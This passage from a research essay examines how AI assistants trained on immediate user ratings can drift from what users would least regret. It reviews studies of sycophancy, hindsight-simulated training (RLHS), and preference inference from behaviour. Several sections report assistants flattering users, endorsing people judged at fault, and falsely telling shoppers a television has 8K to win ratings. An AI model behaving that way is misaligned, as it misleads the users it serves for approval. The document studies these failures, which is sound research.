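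Neither date is clearly the right one. At breakfast the user is still tired and perhaps guilty, and hasn't seen the later effects. At sixty they have seen more, but they have forgotten how tired they were and may have grown attached to the life that followed. A developer could try to avoid the choice by counting every regret at every date, but Bnefsi gives a reason not to. In Greene and Sullivan's example, Jack wins a free dinner for any night in the coming week. If he goes on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that the dinner were still ahead of him, so to avoid all regret he would have to wait until the last possible night. Bnefsi points out that the regret ends with the week, when every possible dinner would be in the past anyway. He thinks such temporary regret doesn't justify putting the dinner off.

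Lasting regret is a more sensible concern than passing regret, but duration can't be the whole test. A person may rightly regret an unkind message and stop after a week only because they forgot about it. For ordinary requests, it seems reasonable to rely on the user's judgment after the main effects have occurred, while they still remember why they chose as they did. That might be the next afternoon for watching another episode and a year later for taking a language course. Choosing a career or having a child offers no such point, because the effects continue and the person changes along with them. The developer could let users choose which of their later selves to trust, but they would have to choose beforehand, so the assistant would be using a reflective preference to define what they would least regret.

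## Ratings given at once and ratings given later

Most of the human feedback that developers train AI assistants on comes from people who have just read the answer, such as a user who presses thumbs-up or a paid rater who compares two replies. An *on-the-spot rating* is a judgement that someone makes of an answer before they know its consequences. A *hindsight rating* is a judgement of the same answer by someone who has seen its consequences, or a simulation of them.

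### Why a rating is partly a forecast

On-the-spot ratings differ from both impulses and reflective preferences. A user can read an answer twice and rate it calmly, and the rating may go against what they feel like doing. For example, someone can give full marks to advice to go to bed and then stay up watching TV anyway. A reflective preference requires knowing the relevant facts, but people often ask a question because they lack those facts, and much of what they believe about the subject when they rate the answer comes from the answer itself.

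Suppose a user asks whether to buy a second-hand car, and the assistant replies that its engine rarely gives trouble. If the user presses thumbs-up, they are in effect predicting that the car will turn out to be a good buy. They haven't driven it yet, and their optimism comes partly from the reply. If the engine is actually known for breaking down, the false reassurance raises the rating even though it makes the advice worse.

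Users can judge some answers without predicting their later effects. A user who asks for a limerick knows whether they like it once they've read it, and someone who asks for a shorter version of their own email can check the result immediately. Ratings become less reliable as an answer's value depends more on what the user does next and on facts they can't check.

RLHF learns from comparisons between replies, so a user's mistaken forecast does little harm in training if it affects every reply equally. Suppose one reply about the car is really worth 5 to the user and another is worth 3. A cheerful user who overrates everything by 2 scores them 7 and 5, and still prefers the better one. But if the worse reply is so reassuring that the user overrates it by 4, they score it 7, and they may score the better reply at its true value of 5 and so prefer the worse one. Random errors tend to average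 out over thousands of comparisons, but if a style of reply regularly leads users to overrate it, training will keep favoring that style.

### Agreeable answers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been keeping this sycophancy in check.

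Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found the same tendency in all 11 models they tested, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the models more than 11,000 questions and statements about personal matters, and used another language model to count how often the replies explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models endorsed users 49 per cent more often than people did.

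Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models still endorsed the writer in 51 per cent of these cases, though they rarely said outright that the writer was right. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. One model credited this user with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

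Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers made the chatbot either sycophantic or critical, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

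After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the other group did. They were 10 per cent less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 62 and 43 per cent for feeling in the right and 28 and 21 per cent for making amends. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic ones.

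Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They also don't seem to have noticed the flattery, since Stanford reports that they judged both kinds of AI equally objective. People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it was no less persuasive.

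The researchers assigned people to the replies at random and got similar results three times, which is strong evidence that on-the-spot ratings favour agreement. The size of this effect is less certain. Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, with nothing in between, so part of the gap in ratings may come from people's dislike of hearing that they were wrong. In the live conversations, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to refuse an apology.

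The experiments also ended too early to measure regret, and some of the flattered participants might never have changed their minds. Someone who takes advice not to apologize and loses a friend can easily conclude that the friend was unreasonable, and would then still give the advice a thumbs-up a year later. A hindsight rating can correct a mistaken forecast only if the user learns from later events that it was mistaken.

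Other effects may build up too slowly for a rating of any single answer to capture. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The effect in the title concerns participants' dealings with other people, so a user who has just had one pleasant conversation with a chatbot can hardly report it.

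### Half a million rated conversations

Participants in an experiment may rate a chatbot differently from people who use one for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning those that could lead a user to believe something false about the world, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them, or call a user's partner "toxic" when asked for a verdict. It might also write every message in a courtship for the user to send unchanged. The researchers speak of *potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the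 user really values or what they did next.

To estimate how common this is, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a more capable one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three severe kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. Those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind about 8 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for software development.

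The researchers took ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up in the flagged conversations with the share in the whole sample.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions against the user's values | Above average for all three |
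| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made inauthentic value judgements | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The last row includes people who sent a message Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then came back to the conversation. Some wrote that they had regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me". By then they had seen how the other person reacted, so they could rate the conversation in hindsight, though they used the same button as everyone else. By contrast, most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them. Someone convinced that their relatives are plotting against them may have ended relationships over that belief and still be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it.

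The low ratings in the last two rows, however, partly reflect how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice tend to rate it badly. Users who acted on a drafted message and were happy with the result wouldn't appear in that row. The comparison therefore shows that some users return with a very different opinion from the one they probably had when they pressed "send", but not that people who act on Claude's advice generally come to dislike it.

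The high ratings in the first two rows don't have this problem, but they could have other causes. Someone who enjoys talking to Claude may both rely on it more and rate it more generously. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have disliked the part that the researchers flagged but liked the rest. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users who chose to leave a rating may also differ from those who didn't. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subject areas, so it is unlikely to come only from personal conversations being rated higher than technical ones.

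The grading model came within one severity level of human graders more than 95 per cent of the time, but it still misclassified some conversations. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time. They would miss a user's regret about a message if the user never told Claude, or told it in a new conversation.

### Whether a preference model corrects the ratings

Developers often train a preference model, also called a reward model in RLHF, rather than training an assistant directly on thumbs-up ratings. They can include other data, such as comparisons that emphasize honesty. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would steer an assistant away from disempowering ones.

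They first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for instance by asking the assistant to validate a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a smaller Claude model instructed to behave badly. For each, they collected 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had another Claude model mark the disempowering ones. The preference model then picked the reply it scored highest from groups of different sizes. The larger the group, the more the preference model influences the result.

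Suppose half of all replies are disempowering and the preference model picks one reply from five. If it always avoided disempowering replies, it would pick one only when all five were disempowering, about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If it always favoured them, it would pick one about 97 per cent of the time. If its choices were unrelated to disempowerment, it would pick one about 50 per cent of the time, however many replies it chose from.

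The actual preference model behaved most like the indifferent one. Choosing from more replies neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor increased it much. This is better than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness still didn't provide much protection on these prompts. The researchers say the prompts aren't representative of normal use. Claude models also wrote the conversations, produced the replies and graded them, so any blind spot these models share would affect the result.

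### Letting the evaluator see what happens

If on-the-spot ratings go wrong because they rely on a forecast, a developer could show evaluators the outcome before asking for a rating. But waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer serious harm to collect training data would be unethical. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the outcomes instead.

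They begin with a user who talks to an assistant until time k and then acts. The user's utility is the total benefit they get over the following N steps:

U = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), for t from k to k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, and θ stands for what the user cares about. The function r gives the benefit at each step, and γ can make later benefits count for less. Liang and colleagues write EU(s, z; θ) for the average utility the user will get if the conversation ends with the world in state s and the user in state of mind z. The user's state of mind matters because it determines what they do.

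The user doesn't know s. They have to estimate it, and so does anyone who simulates the outcome. With a finite number of possible states, the two values that Liang and colleagues compare are

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) × EU(s, z; θ)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(s | w) × EU(s, z; θ)

In the first line, b(s | z) is the probability that the user assigns to state s after the conversation. In the second, P(s | w) is the probability that a "world model" assigns to s using information w. A world model is a system that predicts what will happen, in this work a language model. The two values differ only in whose probabilities they use. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making b more optimistic, but it can't influence P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

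For example, a shopper needs a television with an 8K screen, the sharpest resolution on sale. Buying an 8K television is worth 1 to them, buying one without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The listing doesn't give the resolution, and the world model assigns 8K a probability of 0.3.

| The assistant's reply | Shopper's estimate of the chance of 8K | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
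|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the listing doesn't give the resolution | 0.3 | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that the screen is 8K | 0.9 | Buys | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

Training on foresight favours the false claim over the honest reply, while training on hindsight does the opposite. Liang and colleagues call the first result an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

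They stress that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes come from the assistant's own world model, because errors in that model don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for raising false hopes, but errors in the world model can still reward bad advice. If the model had put the chance of 8K at 0.6, buying would have had a hindsight value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training would still have favoured the false claim.

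### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and features, while a simulated customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. The customer then chose one of the products or none. With RLHF, the larger model judged the chatbot's service straight away, whereas with RLHS it was first told the simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. In both cases it compared two conversations and chose the better one. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice.

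Their measure of true utility is close to the one in the television example. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product does not meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying 1,000 when a suitable television was available for 800 gives 0.8.

As RLHF training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but their true utility fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K that two of the televisions had it, when none did. With RLHS, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and in the same example the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions was suitable. The honesty also carried over to some extent to questions unrelated to shopping. On one set of tests for made-up claims, where higher is better, the original model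 averaged 0.44, the RLHF version 0.43 and the RLHS version 0.50.

All of this training used a language model's judgements rather than people's, so the researchers also tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained with RLHF, and the other half used one trained with RLHS. Each participant received a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution", asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

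| Average result | Chatbot trained with RLHF | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots look about equally good in the first row, and a developer who saw only that row might even pick the RLHF chatbot. But participants who used it lowered their rating by more than a point when they learned how they had done, and their first rating did not correlate significantly with their true utility. For the RLHS chatbot the first rating did correlate with true utility, presumably because participants had accurate information when they gave it.

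This is good evidence that hindsight ratings can reveal false information that on-the-spot ratings miss. It has little bearing on other causes of regret, such as giving in to the temptation of a cheaper television or discovering at home that sound matters more to you than 8K resolution, because the experimenters had fixed what participants wanted. A participant who had known the true resolution from the start would have turned down an unsuitable television. Their reflective preference and their least-regret preference were therefore the same, so the experiment can't show which an assistant should serve when they differ.

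Simulated hindsight would be harder to apply to the bedtime user, who already knows at 23:40 that the episode will leave them tired. The simulation could make the next morning more vivid, but it would add no new facts. If the user's values might change, the simulation would also have to predict what they will care about later, whereas both of Liang and colleagues' formulas use the same θ.

The study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing. A chatbot that wrongly put customers off a good television could therefore avoid a bad hindsight rating. The RLHS chatbot can't have done this to everyone, since its true utility would then have been 0 rather than 0.43. But hindsight ratings could make an assistant too discouraging when people seldom see what they turned down.

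### Asking people two or three weeks later

Outside a simulation, a developer could contact people again once they have had time to act. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 people in Britain in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, though to study the effects of advice rather than to train a model. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. About 95 per cent of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

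Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice. In the control group, which talked about hobbies, 59.5 per cent said they had followed suggestions that came up in the conversation. People were no less willing to follow advice when more depended on it. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent reported following it. Giving the chatbot access to personal details that participants had provided earlier raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

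These figures suggest that a false forecast can have consequences, because many people act on what a chatbot tells them. The figures may be too high, since participants reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to seem cooperative. Luettgau and colleagues also found no overall link between how sycophantic a conversation was and whether people followed the advice. People were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis of separate kinds of sycophancy, and the researchers hadn't varied the flattery experimentally.

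Following the advice didn't seem to leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had lower wellbeing than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also provides little evidence about bad advice, because a filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, fewer than 1 per cent of participants would have received such a reply.

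Good advice can lead to a low wellbeing score straight after a conversation, because talking about debts or a failing marriage is less pleasant than talking about gardening, even if it is more useful. An assistant that maximized how people felt at the end of a conversation might therefore learn to steer them away from difficult subjects. Asking for ratings a few weeks later would avoid that particular mistake.

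But the follow-up also shows that later judgements can be hard to interpret. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice they had followed made them feel better. People who reported following it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The gap was the same in the control group, where the advice concerned hobbies. The advice may have helped in both groups, or people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some may have wanted to justify what they had done, or give the answer they thought the researchers expected.

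The question also differs from asking about regret. Someone who changed jobs on the chatbot's advice may feel better for having done something and still think they should have waited for a better offer. To get closer to a least-regret preference, a developer could tell the person as much as possible about how the alternatives would have gone, then ask what they would choose if they faced the decision again. Even then, outcome bias could distort the answers. To use the answers for training, the developer would need to compare many people who had received different advice about similar decisions, because one user's satisfaction doesn't show whether other advice would have served them better.

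## Inferring least-regret preferences from behaviour

Most users never tell a developer how advice turned out, but the developer usually has a log of what those users did. Suppose the assistant offers the bedtime user another episode at 23:40 on 20 nights, and the user accepts on 16 of them. The developer wants to know whether this user, looking back, would rather have gone to bed.

At least three explanations fit the log. The user may value the episodes enough to put up with the tiredness. They may be present-biased, giving the pleasure too much weight because it is immediate. Or they may misjudge how much watching late affects them, because they never connect their bad afternoons with the night before. The user would probably regret being refused in the first case, but would probably least regret going to bed in the other two.

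### What twenty nights can show

Suppose that under each explanation the user accepts with probability 0.8 on any given night. The chance of exactly 16 acceptances in 20 is then about 0.218 in all three cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after the evidence is its earlier probability times the chance of the evidence under it, divided by the total for all the explanations. If each starts at 1/3, each ends at

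(1/3 × 0.218) / (3 × 1/3 × 0.218) = 1/3

The log has changed nothing, and neither would 160 acceptances in 200 nights. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds produce the same record but require different actions, a procedure that uses only the record must behave the same way in both, so its probabilities of choosing the right action in each add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the record is.

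Now suppose the user switches autoplay off at noon. The developer thinks a present-biased user would do this with probability 0.6, and the others with probability 0.05.

| Explanation | Before the log | After the log | Chance of switching autoplay off | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the episodes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Present bias | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Misjudges the cost | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

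One tap at noon is more informative than twenty nights because its probability differs more from one explanation to another. But the result depends heavily on the figures in the fourth column. The 0.6 applies to a sophisticated user, who foresees the temptation. A naive user would leave autoplay on, and the developer would then calculate a probability of present bias of only 0.4/(0.95 + 0.4 + 0.95) = 0.17, although the bias is just as strong.

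The order of the nights can also help. Suppose the user accepted on all of the first ten nights and on six of the last ten. Someone who misjudged the cost and gradually learned from it might accept with probability 0.95 at first and 0.6 later. Those probabilities make this sequence about 16 times as likely as a steady 0.8 does. The probability of misjudgement would then rise from 0.33 to about 0.89, provided the developer can rule out that the series got worse. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning to get it. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and kinds of learner, and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

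A developer can also change the situation and observe how the user responds. If the assistant showed the user their recent sleep record before each offer, someone who had misjudged how much sleep they were losing should start to refuse, while someone who values the episodes should carry on. But a present-biased user might carry on too. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) similarly finds that changing the rewards can expose a bias that works through a person's beliefs, such as confirmation bias, but can fail to expose one that distorts their actions in a fixed way.

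### Why behaviour is not enough by itself

The example began with only three explanations, which somebody had to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, conclude that without such a choice, an observer could not rule out any preference the person might have.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, so any pair with p(R) = π fits. Every reward function has a planner that fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would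 do in situations that haven't come up, so neither longer observation nor experiments can solve the problem.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

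| Explanation | What the bedtime user wants | How they choose | Choices that go against what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | By fixed routine | None |
| Perfectly rational | Whatever they do | Always the action they want most | None |
| Perfectly perverse | Anything except what they do | Always the action they want least | All of them |

These explanations are short because each needs only a description of the user's behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because it must be enough to reproduce the behaviour. This is close to the worst case for a developer who wants to minimize regret, because explanations that fit the log perfectly and are about equally simple range from those in which the user has nothing to regret to those in which the user should regret every choice.

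Excluding the absurd cases by hand doesn't solve the problem, because a sensible explanation has it too. Suppose the user wants sleep but is bad at resisting television. If we reverse everything they want and also reverse how their planner responds to wants, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

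Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this rather than prove it. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to specify what counts as irrational, which people judge differently across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next.

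A related difficulty arises in economics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a trivial formula always fits the data perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The bedtime user's rewards would be −0.22 for watching and −1.61 for sleeping, which the standard model of noisy choice turns back into 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The developer learns nothing about regret from this fit.

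Inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions that observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they concern what people tend to want or what counts as a mistake. One is revealed preference, the assumption that people choose what they want. Another is that people usually choose the better option and make only random errors. A developer might also assume that calm choices reveal more about what a person wants than late-night ones.

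Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how someone reaches a decision may help us infer what they want. In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob can beat it only if he has two particular cards. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the two cards. These opposite aims lead to the same move. If we could see that she reasoned from the odds rather than from Bob's manner, we could conclude that she wants the money, but only if we had correctly identified which parts of her thinking were about the odds and which were about his manner.

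The 0.6 and the 0.05s in the autoplay calculation also reflect a normative assumption, that people restrict their own choices when they expect to regret them. A user who wants to watch television and always sabotages their own evenings would also switch autoplay off. Nobody takes that explanation seriously, but nothing in the log rules it out. People agree fairly often about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would let a system infer the rest.

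### Building the bias into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what a system can infer once its designers make such assumptions. Their program assumes that people plan sensibly apart from some random error, but may have false beliefs and may give too little weight to later outcomes. It estimates a person's wants, beliefs and biases together from their behaviour.

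In the model, a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias. The person may be naive or sophisticated about this bias.

In the main example, Alice is choosing where to have lunch. Each restaurant gives her one benefit on arrival and another, possibly negative, a step later. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 at once and −8 a step later, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 6 at once and 6 a step later. Alice starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café.

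| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 | 6/6 + 6/7 ≈ 1.9 |
| At the doughnut shop's door | 10 − 8/2 = 6 | 6/3 + 6/4 = 3.5 |

Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the shortest route, comes to the doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She takes a seven-step detour that avoids the shop, because the café is still worth about 6/8 + 6/9 ≈ 1.4 to her by that route.

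The program looks for explanations of routes like these. From Alice's, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the doughnut shop, because she set off towards it, but not strongly enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Beth's detour suggests that she avoids temptation, but if it also leads past a noodle shop that has closed, she may have gone there for noodles, not knowing this. The program keeps both explanations, along with the possibility that she is erratic.

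Evans and colleagues then gave the program a record of three lunches by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, after a detour like Beth's. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person prefers the café. A model without the bias infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as random error. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café.

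The agreement between program and people is encouraging, but it rests on only 27 of 50 people (54 per cent). The diner was a figure on a grid, so nobody could check the answer against what a real person later regretted. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human guesses.

The paper's other experiments show how much people's guesses depend on background knowledge. When 120 people had already seen the diner choose the café twice and knew that the diner had accurate information, they rated temptation as the best explanation. When other participants lacked this background, explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences did better than temptation. The same three explanations could apply to the bedtime user, whose autoplay switch corresponds to Beth's detour.

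The program estimates how good each option is with the bias removed. That estimate matches what a person would least regret if they looked back impartially and still had the same values. It would be a poor guide to the regrets of someone who has forgotten how much they enjoyed the doughnut.

### Why regret is hard to observe

Regret may come weeks after a choice, when the user is exhausted from many late nights and can't say which one they would undo. The developer then can't tell which of the assistant's actions to correct. Regret also depends on the option the user didn't take. On the four nights when the bedtime user said no, the log would look the same whether they fell asleep at once or lay awake wishing they had watched.

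People also often don't act on their regret. A user who wishes they had gone to bed may just drink more coffee and accept the next offer that evening.

The people who do complain are not typical either. People complain more readily when something is plainly broken than when they think the fault was partly their own. Suppose 1,000 users buy a gadget the assistant recommended and 1,000 watch an episode late at night. If 50 regret the gadget and 60 per cent of them complain, the developer receives 30 complaints. If 300 regret the episode but only 5 per cent of them complain, the developer receives 15. A developer who counted complaints would think the gadget was the bigger problem, although six times as many people regretted the episode.

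Actions that undo a choice, such as returning a purchase, deleting an app or cancelling a subscription, are better evidence, because they take some effort and usually follow experience of the result. But people also cancel subscriptions because they have finished the series they wanted to watch or can't afford to continue, and they keep things they dislike because returning them is a nuisance. A developer would learn more by comparing return rates for similar products under the same return rules than by looking at any one rate alone. Such evidence is mostly missing for the bedtime user, because an evening can't be undone.

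### What screen-time limits reveal

Commitment devices provide evidence of a user's preferences even when the user can't undo what they did. Setting a limit for tomorrow is evidence of a reflective preference, not directly of regret. But someone who keeps the limit for weeks has seen how the restricted evenings go and could have lifted it, so keeping it is also some evidence of what they would least regret.

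In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested how many people would use such limits. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app on their phone. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit immediately.

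Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a drop of 16 per cent. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set limits that actually restricted them and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. People who fully endorsed all the time they spent on the apps would have little reason to pay to restrict themselves. The effect faded only slightly, so it probably wasn't due to novelty.

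But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that only offering the tool would have had less effect. Another reason for caution is that about 42 per cent of participants had expressed no wish to change their phone use, according to a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). If the group with limits was typical in this respect, at least a fifth of its members kept restrictive limits without having said beforehand that they wanted any change. Some may have realised during the study that they wanted one, and others may have gone along with the surveys' guidance.

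The same could be true of the autoplay switch. If the app had prompted the user to turn autoplay off, someone who simply values the episodes might do so with probability 0.3 instead of 0.05. The probability of present bias would then be 0.6/(0.3 + 0.6 + 0.05) = 0.63, not 0.86.

Allcott and colleagues also offered some randomly chosen participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps therefore seems to be partly a habit, so a log of heavy use partly reflects earlier heavy use.

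Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. They also learned about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have made the paid period easier. Yet they hardly cut down early, reducing their use by only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take their own habits into account. So people can know about a consequence when asked and still ignore it when they choose, which makes it harder to distinguish misjudging a consequence from being tempted in spite of it. A bedtime user who correctly predicts their tiredness on a questionnaire may not be thinking about it at 23:40.

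The researchers used both experiments to estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for an average of 48 minutes of use a day, or 31 per cent. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on taking the amount people would choose in advance as the right amount. According to the brief, the effect also varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An assistant that applied the average to everyone would be too strict with many users and too lenient with others.

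The limits also don't show that people regret all their use of the apps. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stress that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it. For example, a user may regret the last half-hour they spend on an app each evening but still be glad they spent the first half-hour on it.

The participants were volunteers, and the study took place in 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos became so popular. The experiment is still strong evidence that many people want less of something they keep choosing, but it is weaker evidence about which half-hours they regret.

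### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Users who know that a system learns from their behaviour could try to behave in a way that teaches it what they want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they would have to plan. The model builds on the two selves of Kleinberg and colleagues. The considered self decides whether to start on an item, the impulsive self decides how long to stay, and the algorithm tries to maximize the time spent. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking longer by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress.

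Suppose a tempting item is worth 4 to the user's considered self and a more rewarding one is worth 5, but the tempting one holds everyone's attention for longer. Many other users really do prefer the tempting item, so the algorithm offers it by default. The user can accept it every time and get 4 at each step. Or they can refuse it once, get nothing at that step, and show the algorithm that they are a different kind of user, after which it offers the item worth 5. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, refusing is better when

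5γ/(1 − γ) > 4/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so the user has to look more than five steps ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed the value of the better item divided by the difference between the two values. If the tempting item were worth 4.5, the user would have to look more than ten steps ahead. If it were worth 1, anything above 1.25 would do. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one.

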